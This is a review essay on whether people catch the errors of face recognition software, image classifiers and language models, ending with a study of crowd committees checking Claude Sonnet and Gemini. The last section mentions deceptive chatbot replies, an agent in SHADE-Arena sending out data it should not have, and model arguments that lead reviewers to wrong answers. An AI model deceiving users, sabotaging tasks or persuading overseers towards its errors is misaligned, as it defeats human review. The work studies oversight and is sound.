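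"Machine error" in these comparisons means that at least one of the two models was wrong. (The workshop version, published in December 2025, defines it as a wrong joint verdict but keeps the figure of 363, which the table shows is the number of pairs where at least one model was wrong.) Both models were wrong on 38% of the 363 pairs, but a reviewer who checks only one model would face a higher share of joint errors, 59% of IR50's errors or 51% of LightCNN's. Since people did worse on same-person pairs that both models missed, a reviewer checking IR50 alone would probably catch a smaller share of its missed matches than the annotators caught here.

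Agreement among the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.51 on pairs that both models got right and −0.05 on pairs that the annotators themselves got wrong. The low figure doesn't show that human errors are random slips, because a pair counts as a human error only if wrong answers outweigh right ones, and this selection by itself lowers kappa. For example, three people who judged same-person pairs by tossing coins would score 0 over all the pairs and −0.33 on those the majority got wrong. The paper also reports a kappa of −0.05 on the models' errors, which is harder to explain. Annotators almost always recognised the 126 pairs of different people and usually recognised the other 237 as the same person, and that pattern alone should produce a kappa of about 0.2.

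Averaging three people's answers also hides large differences between them. White annotators erred on 10% of pairs of faces labelled White and 45% of pairs labelled Black. Black annotators erred on 55% of the White pairs and 4% of the Black pairs. Asian annotators did best on Black pairs, so the results only partly fit the finding that people recognise faces of their own race best. The differences may be partly noise, since the study was online and each participant judged ten pairs. If they are real, whether a person shares the model's error on a pair depends a good deal on who the person is.

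### Stricter software leaves harder false matches

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues set the models' threshold so that false matches and missed matches counted equally. Operators who want fewer false matches can require a higher similarity score, which leaves only the pairs that the software scores as most alike. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those pairs also look most alike to people.

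The researchers took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and found the thresholds at which each would accept as matches one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons between different people. They then picked false matches that an algorithm would accept at one threshold but reject at the next stricter one. Each of 801 untrained reviewers judged nine false matches and three genuine matches from one algorithm, without seeing any machine output. All the photographs were high quality, and the researchers had excluded twins.

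Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest band as genuine. They accepted 21% of those from the strictest band, which an algorithm would still accept at a false match rate of one in 100,000. So people and software wrongly match some of the same pairs of strangers. The earlier study's error rate was low, at 4.8%, partly because its threshold was lenient and partly because it averaged three people's answers, whereas Edakoth and colleagues scored each reviewer separately.

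A stricter threshold still reduces the number of false matches that get past both the software and the reviewer, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people's faces. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and at these error rates a reviewer would accept roughly 90 of them. At one in 100,000, it produces ten, and a reviewer would accept two or three.

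Reviewers' error rates in the strictest band also varied by algorithm, from about 17% to 29%. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's mistakes as well as how many it makes. This seems sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four algorithms is thin because each contributed only three pairs to each band, and one unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. About 200 reviewers judged each set, so the study measured the difficulty of those three pairs precisely, but it didn't show what the algorithm's other errors are like. Reviewers also tended to answer "different people" throughout, rejecting a third of the genuine matches, perhaps because three quarters of the pairs they saw were of different people. That tendency would have made them look better at catching false matches.

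### Choosing which pairs to review

If people are better at correcting some model errors than others, it makes sense to have them review those errors first. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues used their data to simulate a review in which people work through the 5,460 pairs in a chosen order and replace the model's answers with their own.

Their first rule is to start with the pairs on which the machine is least confident. The researchers adjusted the models' similarity scores so that each could be read as the probability that two photographs show the same person. Scores near 50% mean the machine is unsure, and many of its errors have such scores. The second rule is to start with the pairs on which the two models disagree. The models disagree on 226 pairs, and in each case one of the two must be wrong. People also do better on these pairs than on those where both models are wrong.

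With both rules, reviewing 10% of the pairs corrected 148 errors and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points from 93.5%. Without them, the same amount of reviewing corrected 27 errors and raised accuracy by about 0.4 points. The 148 corrections included 98 of the 126 false matches but only 50 of the 237 missed matches. The strategy therefore works best where people and models differ most. It is less useful for the 137 joint errors, which the disagreement rule can't be used to identify. Reviewers reach these early only if the models are unsure about them.

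The gain might be smaller in practice. People had judged only 180 of the 5,097 pairs that both models got right, so the researchers counted each one as 28 pairs. A queue that begins with low-confidence pairs will contain many close calls that the models got right, and reviewers may wrongly overturn some of them. A random sample of 180 probably includes few such pairs, so the simulation measures this harm poorly. The researchers also tested the rules on the same data they had used to devise them.

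The amount of human work required and the starting accuracy are also uncertain. The paper counts 546 annotations, one for each pair reviewed, but each human verdict combines three people's answers, so an organisation might need three times as many judgements to get the same accuracy. The simulation starts from 93.5%, but elsewhere the paper puts the models' joint accuracy above 95%. The lower figure is close to the share of pairs that both models got right. Averaging the two models' scores would settle some of their disagreements correctly without human help, leaving reviewers fewer errors to correct.

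### Averaging independent answers

Another approach is to average people's answers with the machine's. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using existing data from 73 people, including 27 professional forensic face examiners and 32 university students. Each had rated 84 pairs of faces on a five-point scale without seeing the machine's scores. The researchers converted the machine's similarity scores to the same range and averaged the two ratings for each pair.

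They measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Averaging helped most when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. The correlation between the difference in their accuracy and the benefit of averaging was −0.90. A less accurate person could still improve on the machine's result if their AUC was within about 0.092 of the machine's (for example, 0.855 compared with 0.947). Most people who were further behind made the result worse than the machine's answer alone.

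Phillips and colleagues didn't count shared errors, but this result bears on them. If a person's ratings were just the machine's ratings with some noise added, averaging the two could only reduce accuracy. Since averaging in less accurate people can help, they must be getting some pairs right that the machine finds difficult. When averaging doesn't help, it doesn't follow that the errors are shared, because a person whose errors are quite different from the machine's may still make so many that the combined ratings are less accurate.

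The researchers also simulated a group in which they averaged a person's ratings with the machine's only if that person was within 0.092 of the machine, and otherwise used the machine's ratings alone. The mean AUC was 0.969. They chose the cut-off that maximised accuracy for these same people, so the method would probably do slightly less well with a new group. A second face matching test showed the same general pattern, with an even wider range of people able to help.

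### When people see the software's answer

The review strategy and the averaging method both rely on people judging the photographs for themselves, which an officer who has just received a match from the software may not do. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, who also ran the two-model study, looked at this next in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025). They had 320 people judge 30 pairs each. Most saw a machine's suggestion after giving their first answer and could then change it.

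The pairs came from the earlier study. One set of 30 held the pairs its participants had been most unsure about, and the other held slightly easier pairs. The researchers created less accurate machines by reversing some of the original machine's scores, so that a confident "Yes" became a confident "No".

| Accuracy of suggestions | Human accuracy on less difficult pairs, before and after | Human accuracy on hard pairs, before and after |
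|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 67% → 67% | 57% → 57% |
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On hard pairs, a machine that was nearly always wrong cut accuracy from 54% to 38%, while one that was nearly always right raised it by only 7 points. People moved towards the inaccurate machine's suggestion on 22% of hard pairs but only 7% of less difficult ones. Those who judged hard pairs also rated accurate and inaccurate machines as about equally useful. Each condition had only 20 people, so the small changes in the table may be noise, but the 16-point fall is large.

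Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong, and their experiment doesn't reproduce real models' tendency to fail on hard pairs. In the earlier study, the models made a disproportionate share of their errors on pairs that people also found difficult. If people follow suggestions most readily on such pairs, a real system would influence them most when it is most likely to be wrong.

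Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, reports that people relied less on poor systems after a brief introduction that let them see how well the systems performed.

People may not correct face recognition software once they have seen its answer, even on pairs they find easy. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, tested people working with a simulated face recognition system. In one condition, the system erred only on pairs that people judging unaided got right more than 89% of the time. Participants often failed to correct these errors, and they also overruled many of the system's correct answers. The people who made 6 errors in 126 false matches did not know that a model had matched the photographs, so an officer checking a reported match could do considerably worse.

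## Image recognition: comparing people and classifiers picture by picture

In object recognition, a person and a classifier each assign a picture to one of 10 or 16 categories, such as dog, chair or boat. Unlike face matching, this task can show whether people and models give the same wrong answers, as well as whether they fail on the same pictures. Researchers have collected many human judgements on this task, although mostly on pictures they had deliberately distorted.

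### Error consistency

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency as a way to compare people and classifiers on individual pictures. It corrects observed agreement, the share of pictures that two judges both get right or both get wrong, for the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the invented person and model, who each err on 14% of items and err together on 5.2%, Cohen's kappa is (0.824 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or about 0.27.

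As with phi, 0 means chance overlap, 1 means complete overlap, and the score equals the error gap when both judges have the same overall error rate. This makes published scores easier to interpret. For a person and a model who each err 14% of the time:

| Error consistency | Human error where model is wrong | Human error where model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 27% | 12% |
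| 0.27 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.33 | 42% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 53% | 8% |

The conversion is less simple when the error rates differ. If H and M are the overall human and model error rates, then

error gap = error consistency × [H(1 − M) + M(1 − H)] / [2M(1 − M)]

The multiplier can be large for a very accurate model. In the earlier example, where the person shares all 20 of the model's errors, error consistency is only 0.22, although the error gap is 88 points. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the person and the model are about equally accurate.

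### What the measure found in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues compared the answers of 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier, with existing data from ten people. The people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second and then chosen one of 16 categories. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes. Others were "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

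On line drawings and cue conflict images, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero. On the cue conflict images, it was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, compared with 0.331 between two people. If people and ResNet-50 each got 14% of pictures wrong, a person's expected error rate would be about 20% on the pictures ResNet-50 got wrong and about 42% on the pictures another person got wrong.

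CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. It scored 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the two networks failed on mostly the same pictures despite their different designs. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue conflict images.

These scores are averages over many pairs of judges, and a score for a single pair is much noisier. Two independent judges with equal error rates could easily score between −0.15 and 0.15 on 160 pictures, the number of line drawings each person saw. For the 1,280 cue conflict images the range is about −0.05 to 0.05, so a score of 0.068 for one person and one network is only just distinguishable from chance.

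### LAION-C

Distortions such as blur are now common in the pictures that models learn from, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six that are unlikely to appear in training data. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from unrelated pictures. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, from almost harmless to so strong that the picture is nearly impossible to recognize.

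Nineteen people judged 11,400 distorted pictures in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each one and two more to choose among 16 categories. They were right 47% of the time on average, and the best of them 55%. The most accurate of the 58 vision models tested was right 67.5% of the time. (The newest models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.)

Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to one part of the paper, and from 0 to 0.4 according to another. If a person and a model are each wrong on half the pictures, as is roughly the case here, a score of 0.15 means that the person errs on 57.5% of the pictures the model gets wrong and 42.5% of those it gets right. At 0.45, the gap is substantial, with figures of 72.5% and 27.5%.

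Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models recognise objects differently from people, and they have some evidence for this apart from the consistency scores. At the highest intensity, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still do well, probably by using the background that remains visible. The scores are hard to interpret because only one person judged each picture, so nobody knows how consistent two people would be with each other. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people score about 0.39 with each other on an older set of distorted photographs. If the figure for LAION-C were similar, the most human-like models would be about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

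Combining pictures with different levels of distortion can also raise error consistency. Li and colleagues compare each model with a single list of human answers, which seems to combine all five levels. Suppose that people and a model each err on 10% of pictures at the lowest level, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that their errors are independent within each level. Over the whole set, they are both wrong 33% of the time and both right 33% of the time, compared with the 25% for each expected by chance from their overall error rates of 50%. Error consistency is then 0.32, entirely because heavy distortion makes pictures harder for everyone. This shared difficulty would matter to a reviewer whose pictures varied this much in quality, but it doesn't show that people and models tend to err on the same pictures when the quality is the same.

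### Whether the wrong answers match

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. Misclassification agreement, the measure from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, applies the same kind of chance correction to the labels given on joint errors:

misclassification agreement = (share of joint errors with matching labels − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The expected share depends on how often each judge uses each label. Suppose the invented person and model choose among 16 categories, spread their wrong answers evenly, and give the same wrong label on 20 of their 52 joint errors. About 6% of the labels would match by chance and 38% do match, so misclassification agreement is about 0.34.

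The correction is slightly too small, because two judges who are both wrong can't have chosen the correct label, so their answers are a little more likely to match. This hardly matters with 16 categories, but with four, judges who choose at random among the wrong answers would score 0.11 rather than 0.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues calculated error consistency and misclassification agreement for pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs on 14 sets of distorted images. Many pairs scored high on one measure and low on the other. High error consistency with low misclassification agreement was most common on badly corrupted images, where the judges failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. Low error consistency with high misclassification agreement was most common on images that both judges usually got right. Most of their errors fell on different pictures, but when both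 got the same picture wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer, perhaps because a dog looked like a cat to both.

On both measures, the most closely aligned pairs were pairs of models, and pairs of a person and a model were generally the least aligned. A reviewer needs both results, since high misclassification agreement matters little when joint errors are rare. If joint errors are common, this agreement indicates how many of them will pass without visible disagreement.

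### Pictures that are hard for machines and pictures that are hard for people

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, used ordinary photographs instead of distorted ones. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories. Three people had labelled each picture online, with about 82% accuracy. The researchers trained 13 classifiers on 40,000 of these human labels, including the mistakes, and tested them on another 10,000 pictures. All 13 were more accurate than the people whose labels they were trained on, at 84.5% to 90%.

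Liu and colleagues report how often at least one member of a pair was right, which also shows how often both were wrong. A classifier trained in the standard way erred on 15.0% of pictures and a person on 18.1%. Both were wrong on 4.2%, compared with 2.7% expected by chance. The person therefore erred on 28% of the pictures the classifier got wrong and 16% of those it got right, an error gap of about 11 points. The error consistency is about 0.1.

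The same calculation shows who would make the best check on this classifier:

| Who checks | Overall error rate | Error rate where the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 18% | 28% |
| Majority vote of three people | 9% | 19% |
| A more accurate classifier | 10% | 51% |

One person would catch 72% of the classifier's errors. The second classifier would catch only 49%, although it makes little more than half as many errors as the person overall. Across all 13 classifiers, a person erred on between 26% and 31% of the pictures the classifier got wrong. (Another similarity score in the paper suggests that human and machine errors are not aligned at all, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

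Liu and colleagues also compared the wrong labels that people and machines gave. Two machines gave the same wrong label much more often than a person and a machine did, and the researchers conclude that people and machines make different mistakes. But they found no difference between how well a person's wrong labels matched a machine's and how well they matched another person's (p = 0.97). People's mistakes were varied, and there is little sign here of a kind of mistake that people make and machines don't.

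Liu and colleagues then sorted the pictures by difficulty, and the result depended on whether they measured difficulty for people or for classifiers. When they sorted by a classifier's confidence, its accuracy rose steeply with confidence, but human accuracy rose only slightly. The fitted lines had slopes of 1.00 for machines and 0.11 for people. When they sorted by how many other classifiers were right, the slopes were 1.00 and 0.08. These lines fit the human data only roughly. The human line from the second sort never rises above 76%, even though people were right on 82% of pictures overall, so it probably understates how much better people do on pictures that are easy for machines.

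When the researchers instead sorted pictures by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, both human and machine accuracy fell sharply as difficulty increased. Both results would occur if nearly every picture that is hard for people is also hard for machines, but many other pictures are hard for machines too. Machines would then be likely to mislabel a picture that people struggle with, but most of their errors would be on pictures that most people find easy. Careless slips by the labellers would have a similar effect, since they can happen on any picture. Taking a vote among three people halved the error rate of one person, so slips and other individual mistakes must have been common.

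If the same pattern held in a review queue, slow or conflicting human answers would be a better warning of joint errors than low machine confidence. Low confidence would still be useful for finding errors that people can correct. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing a classifier's answer with a person's whenever the classifier's confidence was 0.6 or lower. This raised the standard classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.1%, higher than either achieved alone. Accuracy rose to 93.2% when the replacement was the majority vote of three people, but only to 87.3% when it was another classifier's answer. The researchers chose the 0.6 threshold using accuracy on the test pictures, so the gains would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

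### How alignment changes as pictures get harder

Comparing distortions is difficult because their settings have no common scale. A given amount of blur might correspond to almost any loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues solve this by measuring how much each distortion reduces human accuracy. They convert accuracy to log-odds and calculate

difficulty score = (average with distortion − average without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

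More negative scores mean harder pictures. The researchers scored 65 combinations of distortion and intensity from an existing dataset and used a statistical clustering method to divide the scores into four groups. The first group consists of undistorted or barely distorted pictures. The "near" group is moderately difficult, and the "far" group is severely difficult. In the "extreme" group, people do no better than guessing.

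Pairs of people were most consistent with each other on moderately difficult pictures. For some distortions, their error consistency was slightly higher than on clear pictures, although they made more mistakes. The researchers suggest that mild distortion mainly affects pictures that were already somewhat ambiguous, and that these are mostly the same pictures for everyone. People also often gave the same wrong label, as if the distorted picture looked like one particular other object.

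When pictures were severely distorted, people agreed less about which ones they could recognise, and their wrong labels matched even less often. Both measures were close to zero in the most distorted group, as the covariance formula predicts when every picture is equally hard. Shared errors are therefore most concentrated at intermediate difficulty, where people can recognise some pictures but not others.

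Pictures with very little contrast were an exception. People agreed closely about which ones they could recognise but rarely gave the same wrong label, presumably because they could see almost nothing in the others and had to guess.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues then divided each model's alignment with people by people's alignment with each other, averaging over error consistency and misclassification agreement. On moderately difficult pictures, CNNs were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches. On severely difficult pictures, vision transformers were more human-like, and the error consistency of CNNs with people fell almost to zero for blurred or noisy pictures. Models trained on pictures together with text were among the most human-like at both levels of difficulty. No model was as closely aligned with people as people were with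 one another.

Only four people judged each combination of distortion and intensity, giving six pairs, so the human baseline is imprecise. Dividing by it can also mislead, because a model's ratio may rise on harder pictures when people begin to disagree with each other, even if the model's errors have not become more like theirs. Even so, a single score over pictures of every difficulty, as in LAION-C, can hide large differences between difficulty levels.

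### Changing how a model is trained

Models in these comparisons usually differ in several ways at once, such as design, size and training data, so it is hard to tell what makes one model's errors more human-like. Chang Ortega and colleagues varied only the training goal. A *discriminative* model learns to predict the label from the picture, and a *generative* model learns what pictures in general look like. They trained 11 versions of the same network with different mixtures of the two goals, from purely discriminative to purely generative, and compared them with people on six benchmarks, one of which measured error consistency on distorted photographs.

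On all six, the most human-like version was a mixture, often close to half and half. If this holds up, error alignment depends partly on choices made by developers and is not fixed by the difficulty of the task. (Whether developers should want human-like errors is disputed, since a reviewer is less likely to catch them.)

A mixture did best on all six benchmarks, but nine of the 11 versions were mixtures, so this would happen about 30% of the time if the best version on each benchmark were random. The best versions were often near the middle, which is more persuasive evidence. The study also used only one type of network, and the other five benchmarks measure different things, such as whether a model judges glossiness as people do.

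### From distorted pictures to ordinary review

Researchers distort pictures because clear ones produce too few errors to compare. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the people and networks studied by Geirhos and colleagues were both right about 96% of the time. Distorted pictures produce plenty of errors, and researchers still know what the originals showed. Distortion can also reveal what a model relies on. If removing surface texture sharply lowers a model's accuracy but barely affects people's, the model must depend on texture more than people do.

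These experiments are good evidence that people and models don't have to fail on the same items. In 2020 they often failed on almost unrelated sets of pictures, even though both could recognise the objects in clear photographs. A high score is harder to interpret, because two judges can fail on the same pictures for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for showing that two judges use the same strategy.

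An organisation can't use these experiments to predict how large the error gap will be among its own reviewers. The gap depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, which experimenters choose and which may differ from the mix in the organisation's work. The viewing conditions are also unusual. Someone checking a model's decision can normally look for longer than 2.5 seconds, enlarge the picture or ask a colleague, which may prevent many of the errors people make in these studies. The gap will grow if this mainly prevents errors on pictures the model gets right, and shrink if it mainly prevents errors on pictures the model also gets wrong.

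How far these results apply to ordinary work also depends on what makes the pictures difficult. Blur, noise and poor contrast occur in security footage and medical scans, so results for those distortions may carry over to some extent. Photographs rebuilt from other photographs don't occur in ordinary review work, where a model's errors are more likely to involve unusual objects, odd angles or ambiguous categories in clear pictures. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues tested models on naturally difficult photographs and videos, but they had no human answers for them and call for more studies of that kind. The 11-point gap in the CIFAR-10 data is the closest evidence on such errors, although the pictures were tiny and the people were online labellers with no particular reason to be careful.

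## Facts, reasoning and safety judgements: people compared with language models

Language models can attempt almost any question that people can put into words, so researchers can compare people and models on tasks much closer to checking an AI system than naming the object in a blurred photograph. Shi and colleagues used questions such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. People working unaided were wrong on 63% of the items that a model got wrong and 24% of those it got right. They therefore answered correctly on more than a third of the items the model got wrong, but when they had a model's help they did so on only about a fifth.

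### The unaided result

The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Each model answered every item five times, and the researchers took its most common answer. In July and August 2026, 416 people recruited through the website Prolific made 35,613 judgements, with three for each item without help and three more under each of two kinds of assistance. The researchers again took the most common answer from each set of three, so "people" here means groups of three.

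The unaided committees and Sonnet were about equally accurate:

| | Sonnet wrong | Sonnet right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee wrong | 22.0% | 15.5% | 37.5% |
| Committee right | 12.7% | 49.8% | 62.5% |
| Total | 34.7% | 65.3% | 100% |

People were wrong on 63% of the items the model got wrong and 24% of those it got right, an error gap of about 40 points. Both were wrong on 22% of all items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The results for Gemini are almost the same, with human error rates of 64% and 22%.

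Shi and colleagues emphasise that the committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. This is compatible with strongly aligned errors, because Sonnet made so many errors that the committee could get most of the same items wrong and still correct Sonnet on many others. If their errors had been independent, the committee would have corrected Sonnet on about 22% of items.

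Pooling easy and hard datasets could alone produce a gap this large, as can pooling pictures with different levels of distortion. The paper gives separate accuracy figures for its 3,163 test items, which readers can use to calculate the error rates within each dataset.

| Dataset and question | Test items | Human error where Sonnet is wrong | Human error where Sonnet is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot carry out this task? | 511 | 54% | 5% |
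| CulturalBench: which of these answers about a culture are true? | 1,227 | 60% | 17% |
| Liar's Bench: is the AI's last message deceptive? | 371 | 72% | 31% |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 238 | 78% | 42% |
| FACTS: factual questions that need a web search | 240 | 47% | 13% |
| Attune: which of two replies did a user prefer? | 412 | 64% | 45% |
| SHADE-Arena: is an AI agent secretly doing something harmful? | 106 | 48% | 35% |
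| Diff-Aware: questions about bias, drawn from legislation and medicine | 58 | 56% | 63% |

The gap is positive in seven of the eight datasets. The exception, Diff-Aware, has only nine Sonnet errors, too few to tell us much. Over all the test items, the committees and Sonnet were both wrong on about 660, compared with about 370 expected from their overall error rates. Differences in difficulty between datasets explain roughly 50 of the 290 surplus joint errors, and the rest arise within datasets. Some datasets mix several kinds of question, so differences in difficulty between those kinds may explain part of the remaining surplus.

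Wrong reference answers are a smaller worry here than in studies of very accurate models, because genuine errors are so common. The researchers wanted datasets with at least 90% of labels correct. If all the items were yes/no questions and one label in ten were wrong at random, correcting the labels would reduce the gap only from 40 points to about 37. Systematic labelling errors could matter more. In one SHADE-Arena transcript, the AI agent did send out data it shouldn't have, as the model's answer stated, but the label seems to record whether the harmful task succeeded rather than whether the agent behaved suspiciously. Attune's items leave out earlier parts of the conversation that the original user had seen, so a reasonable answer may be marked wrong.

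The gap might also differ on tasks that models usually get right. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since people have little to correct when a model is nearly perfect. This excluded two tests of whether a model can detect sabotage or cheating, on which the screening model scored about 96%. Sonnet's 35% error rate is therefore partly due to how the researchers chose the items.

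The raters were crowd workers, not trained reviewers, and nobody knows how many looked things up online. Some datasets also had very few raters. Eleven people gave all the unaided answers to the 640 SafeAgentBench items, about 175 each, so a few unusually careful or careless people could have changed the result substantially.

### The errors people corrected

On SafeAgentBench tasks with specified objects and actions, the committees were better at recognising unsafe tasks and Sonnet was better at recognising safe ones. The committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. Sonnet accepted 15 safe tasks that the committees refused, and the committees accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

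In one part of Liar's Bench, a trading program receives insider tips and then reports to its manager. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive when people judged them correctly, and the reverse happened with two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. A human reviewer would therefore be useful here for clearing false accusations, but less useful for finding lies the model missed.

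The pattern in CulturalBench has more to do with the question format. Raters and models mark each of four proposed answers true or false, and 93% of the questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, people were right in only 20 and Sonnet in 133. People may have known more about the cultures in the first group, but they may also have guessed that only one answer was supposed to be true. A correct guess of that kind would count as a correction in this dataset but wouldn't be much use elsewhere.

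Human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41, less strongly than the two models' errors correlated with each other (0.60).

### What happened when people had help

In one form of assistance, called Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one was Sonnet's top answer or how confident Sonnet was. The researchers hoped people would notice a correct alternative when Sonnet's top answer was wrong.

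In the other form, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and answered each of them several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the answer, which the rater could edit. The rater had to answer the rest. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. The conditional rates changed a lot:

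| | Human error where model is wrong | Human error where model is right | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unaided | 63% | 24% | 40 points |
| Sonnet, with candidate answers | 79% | 16% | 63 points |
| Gemini, unaided | 64% | 22% | 41 points |
| Gemini, with subtasks | 78% | 11% | 67 points |

With candidate answers, the error gap widened by 23 points. Committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7 points on the items it got right. They corrected about 280 of Sonnet's errors, compared with about 500 for unaided committees. With subtasks, the gap widened by 26 points, as accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the other items.

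The result holds for individual raters as well as for their combined vote. With all eight datasets weighted equally, the gap among individual raters widened by 23 points with candidate answers and by 28 with subtasks.

One item from Liar's Bench shows how this can happen. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the chatbot answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no such information. All three unaided raters gave the reference answer, "deceptive". Sonnet's first answer was "not deceptive", on the ground that a chatbot doesn't know a user's gender, and its alternative was "deceptive". Two of the three raters who saw both arguments chose the wrong one.

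This was typical. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the correct one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. These items were already hard without the arguments, since unaided committees were right on only 28% and 36% of Sonnet's errors in those datasets. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the arguments lowered accuracy further. Hiding the model's ranking didn't prevent this, perhaps because Sonnet's arguments for its preferred answer were more persuasive.

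Subtasks failed in a different way. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. The method was intended to give people the difficult parts, but they mostly checked Gemini's answers. In an Attune item about two replies to a worried writer, one subtask was to choose the more empathetic reply and another was to choose the better reply overall. Gemini filled in the same choice for both. All three aided raters accepted it, although all three unaided raters had chosen the other reply, which the original user also preferred.

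The evidence that assistance caused these changes is good but not conclusive. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. But if the assisted raters had just been less skilled, they would probably have done worse on both kinds of item. They did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following it.

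On FACTS and CulturalBench, the models could search the web when they produced the answers used to sort the items, but not when they assisted people. Raters may therefore have received bad advice on items counted as ones the model got right. This probably helps explain why candidate answers lowered human accuracy on FACTS by 26 points.

Small differences in data handling can also affect the results. An early version of the analysis discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers on CulturalBench because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of the answers given with subtasks. This difference produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on this dataset. Shi and colleagues found and fixed the problem, but they haven't released the ratings, so others can't check for similar problems.

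### Choosing between two answers

Unaided people could correct many of Sonnet's errors, but choosing the human answer whenever the two differ would be slightly less accurate than using Sonnet's answers alone. On the items where exactly one of the two was right, the human committee was right only 45% of the time. Choosing between the answers would improve accuracy only if one could identify disagreements in which the person is more likely than the model to be right.

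The researchers tried to do this using the model's confidence, which they measured in several ways, including asking the model and checking how often it repeated the same answer. They then tried rules such as using the human answer when the model's confidence was low. For each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, they chose the rule that did best on the test items. Even so, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

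One reason for this is that people and the model tend to find the same questions hard, so when the model is unsure, the person may be wrong too. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in 33 disagreements on CulturalBench and Sonnet in 17, while on the reasoning puzzles people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. So when Sonnet was unsure, it made sense to ask a person about the cultural questions but not about the puzzles.

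Sonnet also made confident mistakes on unsafe SafeAgentBench tasks, often giving the same wrong answer five times in a row. Because of this, a rule that chose the answer with more agreement behind it, and kept the model's answer in a tie, missed 39 correct human refusals.

On the test items, unaided people were right and Gemini was wrong 418 times. The same rule chose the human answer in 86 of these cases, but accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, or about 28 items. The rule must therefore have also replaced nearly 60 correct Gemini answers with wrong human ones. A more elaborate statistical rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it corrected none of the 418 errors.

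*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which introduced these methods, reported similar difficulties. It compared human committees with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of items and the committees on 49.9%, including 8.9% that only the committees got right. These figures imply that the committees were wrong on about 71% of the items the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. Choosing between the two answers by confidence added 0.4 points to the model's accuracy.

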